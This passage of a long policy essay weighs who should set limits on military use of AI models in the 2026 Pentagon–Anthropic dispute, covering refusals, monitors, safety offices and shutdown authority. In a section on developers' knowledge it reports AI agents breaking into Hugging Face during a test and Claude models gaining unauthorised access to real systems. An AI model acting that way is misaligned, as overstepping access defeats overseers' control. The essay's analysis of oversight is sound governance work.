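3. Nobody can list in advance every use for which the military would need the supplier's consent.

Therefore, commanders can't rely on a model supplied on those terms.

Michael made this argument most fully to Pirate Wires (2026). After taking over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found what he described as 25 pages of prohibitions in Anthropic's terms, including one on planning "kinetic strikes" (attacks with physical force, such as missiles). During the negotiations, he put scenarios to the company. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base, too many for people to fight off, but an AI-guided laser could destroy them. In another, the military has 90 seconds to respond to a barrage of hypersonic missiles. By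 his account, Anthropic granted an exception for the drones and told him to call whenever he needed one for the missiles. He replied, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department."

Anthropic disputes this. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a spokesperson called a similar account of the conversation "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence. If so, the missile scenario shows more about how badly the two sides were negotiating than about the limits.

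The raid on Venezuela made Michael's concern more urgent. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which he recalled wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next such raid. He took the question to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised that they had no alternative to Claude. Thayer adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates this risk even if it does not intend sabotage. A Lawfare article that questions Hegseth's response also accepts that the government had some reason to worry about Claude's reliability as a purchased product.

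There is little evidence that Anthropic could have interrupted a raid. The company had no remote access and no live filter on the military version of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the monitor on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and that Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission. The more realistic danger is a refusal that Anthropic trained into the model and testers failed to find before the operation.

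A clear contractual prohibition is easier to plan around than Michael suggests. If the contract bars Claude from launching strikes by itself, a commander knows this months ahead and can assign the job to another system. Vague terms and case-by-case permission cause much more trouble. A senior official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, that both limits had considerable gray area and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, unintentionally supports the official on surveillance. He told Scientific American that any mass data collection examined by an AI is "mass surveillance by simple definition", which could include much ordinary intelligence work. The operational argument is therefore strong against a limit that is loosely worded or has exceptions granted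 by phone, and much weaker against a narrow limit that both sides settle in advance.

### Several suppliers

Michael's own remedy for dependence was to buy from every supplier. He said in the podcast that he wanted "all of them," on the same terms, because he needed "redundancy." By early March he had brought OpenAI and xAI into classified work and was trying to add Google.

Replacing Claude took longer than signing those contracts. In February the official who spoke to Axios admitted the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September 11 the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. That would be about seven months after Trump's order. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*,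 wrote in late October that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had yet found an adequate replacement. A second supplier helps a commander during an operation only if its model is already on the network and the staff have practised with it.

Having several working models also weakens the case for excluding a supplier. A commander with three can use one to analyse documents and another for the task that the first supplier forbids. Defenders of exclusion can answer that contractors build models into larger systems, where uses are hard to separate. But the government did not treat all dealings with Anthropic as too dangerous. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April, according to news reports in the California record.

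Having a choice of suppliers also does not fix faults that their models share. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If all the available models misread blurred images, a commander who switches to a more agreeable supplier will still get a model that misreads them.

### The law already sets the limits

The third argument explains why its holders think an "any lawful use" term is safe:

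1. Statutes, the law of war and Pentagon regulations already forbid the uses of AI that the country has decided to forbid.
2. The armed forces obey those rules, with military lawyers to advise commanders.
3. If the rules need to be stricter, Congress and the president should change them.

Therefore, suppliers have no need to add limits of their own.

Michael pointed to a "robust set of laws" on surveillance, long-standing regulations on autonomous weapons, and the government's safety qualification tests. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". On this account, Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to promise not to do things it would never do.

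Michael's scenarios make that last assurance less clear. He told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome, a planned missile shield based partly in space, would need automation because people could not find and hit a missile in the 90 seconds available. AI might also have to tell a warhead from a decoy. "Human involvement" must then include switching the system on beforehand.

A commander also cannot judge from a lawful purpose how often the model will be wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misclassifies 5 percent of the objects it sees. Faced with 20 warheads and 180 decoys, it misses one warhead and wastes interceptors on nine decoys, which may be far better than having no defence. If a model with the same error rate chooses targets in a town of 2,000 people, of whom 20 are enemy fighters, it correctly identifies 19 fighters and marks 99 civilians for attack. A commander could therefore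 learn little about using the model in a town from its success at missile defence.

A defender could fairly answer that the law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, so the second use would be illegal anyway. But how well that legal limit works depends on engineering, because the lawyer who has to give that advice needs the model's error rate and can only get it from people who have tested the model under similar conditions.

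Surveillance raises a different problem, because a use can be legal simply because lawmakers did not foresee it. The government can buy commercial data about Americans, and Amodei worried that AI could combine such data into a picture of most citizens' attitudes and loyalties. Scientific American similarly points out that the law was written on the assumption that human analysts would search the records. Michael replied that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet themselves, and that domestic surveillance is "not our business". The first reply shows that the companies are inconsistent, but not that the law is adequate. The second describes the Pentagon's mission, which does not legally bar it from domestic surveillance.

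His better reply is that Congress should close any gap. Daniel Castro, quoted in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026), agrees that private contract terms should not settle these matters, but says that executive pressure should not either. He wants Congress to clarify the limits and the Pentagon to set out a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability. But Tech Policy Press' *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* notes that proposals for guardrails have made little progress in Congress. Until Congress acts, an "any lawful use" term permits any use the law does not prohibit. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, quoted by PBS News' *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*, acknowledged that the law was falling behind but denied that this gave the Pentagon "a blank check".

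Pentagon policy is also easier to change than a statute. Four months after Michael cited existing regulations as a safeguard, a presidential memorandum ordered a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails on military AI (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). An elected president is entitled to do this, which is part of the accountability argument. But a rule that the president can rewrite does little to reassure someone who worries about what the president's appointees will do.

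### Critics who also reject a company veto

Some critics of military AI partly agree with Hegseth that companies should not make these decisions, but for a different reason. Hegseth wants the military to be able to use AI for anything lawful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that a state hands over its own duties when it leaves such choices to a supplier. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), she objects to companies making decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations", including both targeting recommendations and the guardrails that constrain a state's use of a model.

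Her objection applies to permissive companies as much as to restrictive ones. The Intercept obtained a contract document that describes OpenAI's national security models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and the final agreement omits the phrase. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. Whatever the final wording, a developer that trains a model to refuse less has made a choice about its use in war, as Anthropic did when it insisted on two limits.

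An "any lawful use" term removes a company's written limits but does not return that choice to the state, because the company still decides how to train the model and which failures to look for. To take over those decisions, the government would need its own engineers, with enough access to test the model and enough standing to tell a commander that it is not ready.

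## The case for limits kept by the developer

Until governments have such engineers, the company that trained a model will usually know the most about how it fails. Some people conclude that the company should keep a few limits on the model's use even after selling it to the military. Anthropic and OpenAI both took this position in February 2026 and ruled out nearly the same uses, but they disagreed about how to enforce the limits. Anthropic relied on its contract, while OpenAI said a contract alone was too weak and added software and staff.

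### Knowing how the model fails

A language model can diverge from its trainers' goals or repeat mistaken judgements from its training data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted among the undisputed facts that both risks grow when the model acts with little supervision. A customer who sees the model handle ordinary work well may assume it will handle harder work too. The developer has trained and tested the model, so it has a better idea of where the model stops performing well. Anthropic argues that this knowledge entitles it to say which jobs the model isn't ready for.

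In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that current systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable. On this reasoning, the limit should last only until the models are reliable enough.

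"Not reliable enough" could mean that tests have found too many errors or that nobody has run the right tests. According to Sriram's news report on the lawsuit, Anthropic's position is that no one has tested Claude for the two prohibited uses and that it cannot perform them safely. The lack of testing is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't establish that Claude is unsafe for those uses, because an untested model's error rate is unknown. Amodei's statement gives no error rates, so outsiders have to take his judgement on trust.

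Amodei (2026) also responded to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A company that rules out a category of use before signing a contract does not need to approve any particular mission.

### Promises and software

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI criticised other developers because they "relied primarily on usage policies", and said it would back its contract with security-cleared engineers and software it runs itself.

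The criticism is strong because a usage policy works only if the customer obeys it or the developer can discover a breach, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A classifier can block a request even if the user has never read the contract, and an engineer with a security clearance may notice a pattern that the classifier misses.

OpenAI's method would also give a developer more practical authority than Anthropic had. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, although it had no means of interrupting an operation. The Pentagon then signed with OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. It may have done so because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in the contract. The Intercept concludes that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", but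 he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. If OpenAI's software ever blocks something the contract permits, the Pentagon can accuse OpenAI of seeking a veto too.

### Safety judgements and moral judgements

A developer may refuse a use because it expects the model to fail or because it thinks the use is morally wrong. The first reason is a judgement about product safety that better test results could overturn, while a moral objection may stand however well the model works. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would remain of the objection if the model never made a mistake.

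| | Fully autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| "This will fail" | Claude may attack the wrong target | Claude may gather more about Americans than its user intended |
| "This should not be done" | A machine may carry out an illegal order that a soldier would refuse | The government could follow the lives and opinions of a whole population |
| If Claude made no mistakes | Most of the objection disappears | The objection becomes stronger |

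Anthropic's weapons limit rests mainly, but not entirely, on safety. Salon (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that constitutional protections in the military depend on people who would, he hoped, disobey illegal orders. More accurate targeting would not address that concern. Some other safeguard against unlawful orders would be needed, which is a question for constitutional lawyers more than for engineers.

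The surveillance limit rests mainly on a moral judgement. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and a more capable model would make such surveillance easier. In an article for CEPA, a policy institute, Elly Rostoum imagines a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. The agency would save someone with such a rare skill for its most important targets, but software with the same skill could listen to everyone.

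Amodei's example was a system that transcribes conversations in public and maps the political views of 100 million people. Assuming an analyst could read 200 conversations a day, reading one from each person would take 500,000 working days, or about 2,000 analysts for a year. A model removes most of that labour, which had been a practical limit on surveillance that lawmakers never had to write into law.

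Anthropic knows Claude well, which gives it special standing to judge whether the model will fail, but not how much privacy Americans should give up for security. Amodei seems to recognise the problem. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, praised Anthropic's refusal. But in the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he said basic rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to adopt the limits.

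The surveillance limit is easiest to defend as a stopgap until the law addresses AI surveillance. On that view, the limit should end once Congress has legislated, even if Congress permits more than Anthropic would like. A company could still refuse to sell after that, but it could no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law.

### The comparison with aircraft makers

Hegseth told Amodei that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses the planes it buys, according to CBS News. In his article on why Congress should step in, ITIF vice president Castro replies that contractors in fields such as aerospace "routinely impose safety standards, testing requirements and operational limitations."

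In June 2020 Lockheed Martin paused deliveries of its F-35A fighter after maintenance crews found damaged tubes in the system that helps keep the fuel tanks from exploding in a lightning strike. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office, rather than Lockheed, advised commanders to keep the aircraft away from lightning. This is a good precedent for an AI developer that reports a fault or delays a new version, but it gives less support to a contract that forbids the customer to take the risk.

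Castro also mentions a group of companies that pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. That pledge is closer to what Anthropic did, because it excludes a whole category of use for machines that could serve many purposes. A fighter's design already rules out most uses, whereas Claude can summarise documents and, connected to the right equipment, propose targets. The maker of a general-purpose product therefore has more reason to state which uses it excludes.

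The comparison with aircraft is weakest when it comes to inspection. Mechanics can find a damaged tube, replace it and let the aircraft fly near storms again. Engineers have no equivalent check for a language model, since good results on one set of images don't guarantee good results on another. The lack of such a check makes a warning from the developer more valuable but also harder for the Pentagon to verify.

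Michael pointed out another difference between models and planes. In remarks quoted by Semafor, he said Boeing could use Claude for commercial jets, but he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with it because its answers might reflect Anthropic's "policy preferences". He had a point, but it undermines Hegseth's comparison of a model to a Boeing plane, because every developer's model has trained tendencies to refuse or to favour some answers, which a plane does not have.

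### Profit and secrecy

Critics of developer limits doubt the companies' motives. Michael wrote in a post quoted by The Free Press Journal that the Pentagon would not "bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company". By its own estimate, Anthropic put billions of dollars of revenue at risk by refusing, which suggests it was not simply chasing money. But the dispute also brought it attention. The Decoder reported that Claude temporarily ranked first among free downloads in Apple's App Store. Government lawyers later pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. The California judge gave these reports little weight because she had already suspended the penalties.

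Commercial pressure is more likely to weaken limits than to create needless ones. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues note in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in 2025. Anthropic had once promised to stop training new models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, but it released a looser version of that policy on February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Anthropic kept its two contractual limits, but a safety system is fragile if it depends on a company remaining willing to lose money.

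Secrecy can also hide a use that gradually crosses a developer's line. Suppose an officer reviews 10 targets an hour proposed by a model, with six minutes for each. If the pace rises to 200 an hour, the officer has 18 seconds for each. A person still approves every strike, so the weapon is not fully autonomous, but the approval may have become a formality. A developer that cannot see classified use would not know that the pace had changed.

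Even perfect compliance with Anthropic's weapons limit would allow this. Four organisations similarly argued, in a court brief that supported neither side, that the limit overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, according to Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026). OpenAI's engineers with security clearances might notice the faster pace, but secrecy rules would stop them from warning the public, and the government could withdraw their clearances.

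### A rival can take the contract

If one developer refuses, the military can buy from another. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

Refusal could even make the outcome worse. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a company's model makes 4 errors in 100 decisions and its rival's makes 6. If the company supplies its model, the military gets 4 errors per 100 decisions. If it refuses, the expected number is 6 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that nobody else steps in. Refusal reduces errors only if *p* is greater than one third, and with several willing suppliers *p* may be close to zero.

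One reply is that a refusal from the best supplier delays the military, which gives engineers time in which they may fix the fault and Congress time in which it may act. A defence official said in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them". The delay gets shorter as rival models catch up.

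A developer's refusal can also change what its rivals agree to. On March 2, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Four days earlier, Amodei had complained about the legal gap this ban addresses. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible and did not credit Anthropic, but the timing suggests that the public dispute helped bring about the change.

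Limits would bind the military much more firmly if every leading developer insisted on them. OpenAI moved slightly in this direction when it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to all AI companies. But a united front would also strengthen the objection about democracy, because a government can work around one company's refusal, while suppliers acting together could deny elected leaders a lawful capability altogether. Joint refusal would be easier to justify if the developers refused only what their engineers could show to be unsafe.

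### What developers do not know about their models

Events in 2026 showed that developers can misjudge their own systems. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A developer that cannot keep a model within the limits of a test may not know how the model will behave in a war.

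Surprising behaviour by a model counts more heavily against a developer's assurances than against its warnings. It is a reason to keep the model away from weapons, which is what Anthropic wanted. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance that "we are confident that this cannot happen". Officials also still needed the companies' help after the July incidents. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials and the companies were developing secret safety measures together.

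A developer's incomplete knowledge weakens the claim that it should have the last word on reliability. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude on the kinds of task it has in mind, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The developer may know that a model tends to be overconfident about poor images, while the military knows how poor the images will be. Estimating how often the model will pick the wrong target requires both pieces of information.

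## The case for an independent safety office, and the doubt that any office lasts

An office of the state could hold both pieces of information, because its engineers could test a model as the developer does and their security clearances would let them see the real imagery and orders. It would also avoid Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, since Congress could create the office and later change or abolish it. Safety engineers who favour such an office care most about who pays its staff and writes its rules, because they think experts keep the power to stop a system only if its operators control neither. Scholars who study accidents have given reasons to doubt that any office can stay this independent once an organisation depends on the system.

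### The lesson of the Columbia accident

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard the damage as a maintenance job. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of it. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown whether it was. The board wrote that operators should have to show that a flight is safe, and that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof".

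A safety engineer could fall into the same trap with a military AI model. If she suspects that the model mislabels vehicles, the commander may ask for proof, but the proof is in classified logs that the commander controls.

The board blamed a concentration of powers in the Shuttle Program, which was responsible for schedule and cost but also controlled the safety requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal. The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and not responsible for schedule or cost. The authority would write the technical standards, grant all waivers, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The board drew on the Navy's submarine and reactor programmes, which already kept such decisions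 away from programme managers.

Each of these powers removes a way for a programme to avoid the office's oversight. The shuttle was flying with more than 3,200 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy it, and nobody had reviewed over a third of them in ten years. A programme that decides what counts as an anomaly also largely decides what anyone investigates, and one that funds its own safety checks can pay for fewer of them.

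Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who took part in a forum held by the board, adds a condition. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, argue that safety staff need independence from project managers but not from engineering. NASA had put its safety staff in the quality assurance office, a low-prestige group outside mainstream design work. They went into meetings where the other side nearly always knew more. NASA (2013), explaining reforms meant to establish an independent technical authority, later expressed accountability as a formula:

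**accountability = responsibility × authority × capability**

An office with very little authority scores low on this formula no matter how expert its staff are. For AI, capability would include a copy of each model, computers to run it on, and access to the logs.

### Calls for such an office in AI

Rosen argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that contracts cannot replace statutes and structured oversight. She quotes the claim in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model's behaviour departs from what its makers intended. Officials working under that instruction are badly placed to set their own safety margins.

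More detailed designs come from people planning for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or to widen what an existing one may do. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the developers would have to make the case that continuing was safe, so the burden of proof would fall on them, as the Columbia board wanted. Staff would also have to report a dangerous capability well before it reached the level that requires a pause, to give leaders time to act.

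*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, includes a weaker version of a safety office. A former intelligence executive suggested a full-time "ombudsman of AI control" with deep technical expertise, who would have "some amount of authority" over development and deployment and would report to the project's leaders. Those leaders would also be trying to win a race with China, so the ombudsman would lack the independence that the Columbia board recommended. But the report also suggests that major decisions need sign-off from several leaders, including one who represents concerns about controlling the AI. It also calls for overseers to talk directly to researchers, because some AI companies used their policy teams to filter what officials heard.

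Congress has not created such an office for the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, part of the annual defence act, put the department's own chief digital and AI officer in charge of a team that assesses AI models. A Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would give the early review of autonomous weapons to a senior general or admiral and two under secretaries, one of them in the post Michael held during the dispute.

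### How NASA's earlier safety offices faded

NASA had created safety offices before, usually after fatal accidents. In 1967, after a fire killed three astronauts, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the Challenger accident of 1986, a presidential commission asked for an office with direct authority over safety, but NASA created one without it. Government auditors found in 1990 that NASA still had no "independent and effective safety organization". Another review reached much the same conclusion in 1999, as the Columbia board recounts.

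Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how one panel lost its independence without anyone abolishing it. NASA set it up in 1981 under the safety office to review hazards on the shuttle. Shuttle Program managers first asked to send a few advisers. After some years the advisers became members, and eventually they began to lead the panel. By 2000 the programme was responsible for the panel, supplied its chair and had more representatives on it than the safety engineers. A proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes failed after an uproar. By then the panel reviewed only problems outside NASA's past experience, which excluded foam strikes because NASA had seen many of them.

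Safety offices decline partly because they succeed. When an office prevents accidents, other people conclude that they never needed it. A cut to its staff may take years to contribute to an accident, so the first cuts look harmless and encourage more. Warwick quotes the Columbia board, which had "no confidence" that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

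Supporters of an independent safety office can say that NASA never tried one, since none of these offices had both its own money and sole control over waivers. Doubters will ask why NASA still hadn't granted those powers after losing two crews. NASA was also working in peacetime, whereas a general who wants a waiver can argue that soldiers will die without the system.

### Complexity and tight coupling

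The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the most pessimistic theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the theory's two main ideas. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly changes others. In a system with both, small failures combine unexpectedly, and the effects spread before operators understand what is happening. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable.

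He also argued that safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in a Michigan reactor, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Military AI could develop the same properties. Suppose one model summarises intercepted messages, another uses the summaries to rank targets, and a third assigns aircraft. Even if each passes its own tests, a mistranslated place name could become a high-priority target and then a pilot's orders within minutes. On Perrow's account, a safety office would approve all three models and miss the danger in the connections between them. War would make this worse, because commanders under pressure cut the pauses in which someone might notice a mistake. A stop order would also do more harm in wartime, since switching off the first model would disrupt the other two.

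Dulac and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but think Perrow gave up too early, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra checks. Designers can also separate the parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. An AI office could require staff to check each summary before it reaches the targeting model, and require units to practise working without any of the models. It would have to impose these requirements before deployment, while commanders can still do without the models. If it learns only during a war that nobody can work without them, it has probably lost its chance to stop them.

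### Competing goals and secrecy

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's pessimism against a rival view, high reliability theory, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear commands. High reliability theory holds that well-run organisations can avoid disasters by putting safety first, adding backups, training staff thoroughly and learning from mistakes. Nuclear commands should have been a favourable case for the theory, since their leaders had strong reasons to prevent an accident. Sagan found a history of close calls, which he attributed partly to the organisations' internal politics.

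He begins with competing goals. A general may sincerely want safety, but the units below also care about readiness, budgets and careers, and may bend a safety rule that gets in the way. Secrecy then stops the organisation from correcting itself. Units have a reason to play down their mistakes, because reporting them invites blame. Classification keeps outsiders from finding out, and it can keep one part of the command from learning what happened in another. The record therefore looks reassuring to leaders partly because mistakes are poorly reported.

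In later work on guards at nuclear sites, Sagan added that extra checks can make people less careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that one reviewer misses 10 percent of the dangerous faults in a model. A second, equally careful and independent reviewer would cut the misses to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and each now misses 40 percent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, which is worse than one careful reviewer alone. Adding a safety office could do harm in the same way if developers and commanders then check less.

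Sagan's account implies that a safety office will hear less in wartime, just when new uses are producing new faults. Dulac and colleagues point to a similar change on aircraft carriers. In peacetime a crew can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, but in war the larger operation's goals take priority over the carrier's. They cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, as a sign of how combat affects a careful organisation. They say they found no statistics comparing carrier accident rates in peace and war, so they rely on a few cases here.

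An office could counter some of this by reading a model's logs itself instead of waiting for reports. But the logs would not show whether a building that the model identified was really a weapons depot. The office would still depend on the unit that struck the building for that information.

### Exceptions that become normal

In Sagan's commands, at least some people knew that they were bending a rule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can drift into danger while everyone follows the rules. Challenger broke up in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. When the shuttle came home safely, that amount of damage became the standard against which they judged the next, slightly worse case.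 Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The Columbia board found the same habit 17 years later and, borrowing a phrase of Sagan's, said that NASA had turned "the experience of failure into the memory of success".

Suppose a safety office allows a targeting model to misidentify at most 2 percent of vehicles. A new version misidentifies 3 percent, but commanders need it urgently, so the office grants a waiver. No disaster follows. The next version misidentifies 4 percent, which looks like a small step from 3, so the office grants another waiver. Three more such steps bring the rate to 7 percent, more than three times the original limit. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the waivers were safe. Even if each operation carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, a unit would have about a 60 percent chance of completing 50 operations without one.

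Feaver's condition for compliance doesn't help here, because the office approved every step and nobody broke a rule. Control over waivers, which the Columbia board thought important, does not protect an office whose engineers gradually change their idea of what is normal. Vaughan's account suggests a wartime office could keep its budget and its veto but seldom use the veto.

Vaughan still recommended more safety oversight. In testimony to the Columbia board, reported by Hawaii Reporter, she also called for more independent and more visible engineering assessments, and for regularly opening NASA's decision-making to outsiders. Outsiders compare a model with the original limit because they have not watched that limit being relaxed. A classified programme would have to find outsiders with clearances and replace them before they also got used to the exceptions.

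### A project run by the state

If the government built the models itself, the developer, the operator and the safety office would all answer to the president. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He warned that managing a rapid leap in AI capability would be very tense and that failure could be catastrophic. But he trusted the constitution to restrain whoever ran the project, writing that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*).

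As of December 2026, the leading developers are still private companies, and Congress has mostly considered studies. DefenseScoop (2025) described plans for a Pentagon committee on AGI. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a House proposal from June, would have the Pentagon assess the value of running its own AGI project and examine the project's chain of command.

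Other writers trust that chain of command less than Aschenbrenner did. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a political appointee serving for four years might wield more power than any leader in history. It recommends that the project answer to elected representatives and be able to halt if spies get in, if the AI looks too hard to control, or if oversight is failing. It says these checks must be built early, but concedes that they slow a project down and that secrecy limits how many people can take part in its decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly suggests that a national project may be the most secure kind but could be used to undermine democracy.

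Researchers at Forethought doubt that the checks would last. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they point out that competing companies limit one another's power because each has to survive in the market. Checks inside a single project would be "a matter of policy", which leaders can reverse. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power". A single project would also leave fewer outside experts able to expose wrongdoing. They tentatively conclude that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but stress their uncertainty.

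Hastings-Woodhouse's board partly addresses these doubts, because it would be set up by statute, which is harder to reverse than a policy. But members of Congress would have to notice that the project was ignoring the board, and most of what they knew would come from the project itself. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI took the work. If there were only one project, no rival could replace its engineers, so their refusal would have more effect. But anyone who lost a job for refusing would have nowhere else to do the same work.

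Pausing might also get harder. Forethought argues that a government that merged the companies to beat China would find it politically difficult to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. *Against Aschenbrenner* contends that describing AI as a national security race helps bring the race about. A safety office inside such a project that asked for a pause would be asking its superiors to give up the project's purpose.

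Some later Forethought work is more favourable to government control if several governments share it. *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a kind of world government, and argues that this strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democracies, with fixed votes and a time limit. Partners could then object if one president wanted to override the safety office. The time limit would help only if the partners could still enforce it when it expired.

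### Four disagreements about facts

People who would leave the decision to officials, to developers or to an independent office disagree partly about values. They also disagree, with one another and with those who doubt that any office lasts, about four matters of fact:

1. **Who can technically stop a model.** A developer or a safety office that cannot reach the running copies depends on commanders to carry out its decision.
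2. **What happened to experts when their weapons became operational.** The doubters expect the experts to have lost control, and nuclear weapons provide the longest record.
3. **Why some technical offices kept a veto.** The Navy's programmes are the best evidence against the doubters, unless they lasted for reasons that nobody can reproduce for AI.
4. **Whether present institutions resemble those offices.** If they do, officials could keep the final decision and still face a serious check. If they don't, a developer's limits may be the only ones that operators did not write for themselves.

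## Who can change or switch off a deployed model

Whether anyone can stop a model depends first on who operates the computers it runs on. The model keeps answering until someone with access to those computers closes the accounts, changes the software or cuts the power, even if a developer has written limits into a contract or a safety office has issued an order. Anthropic did not have access to the computers running the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

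### Who runs each step

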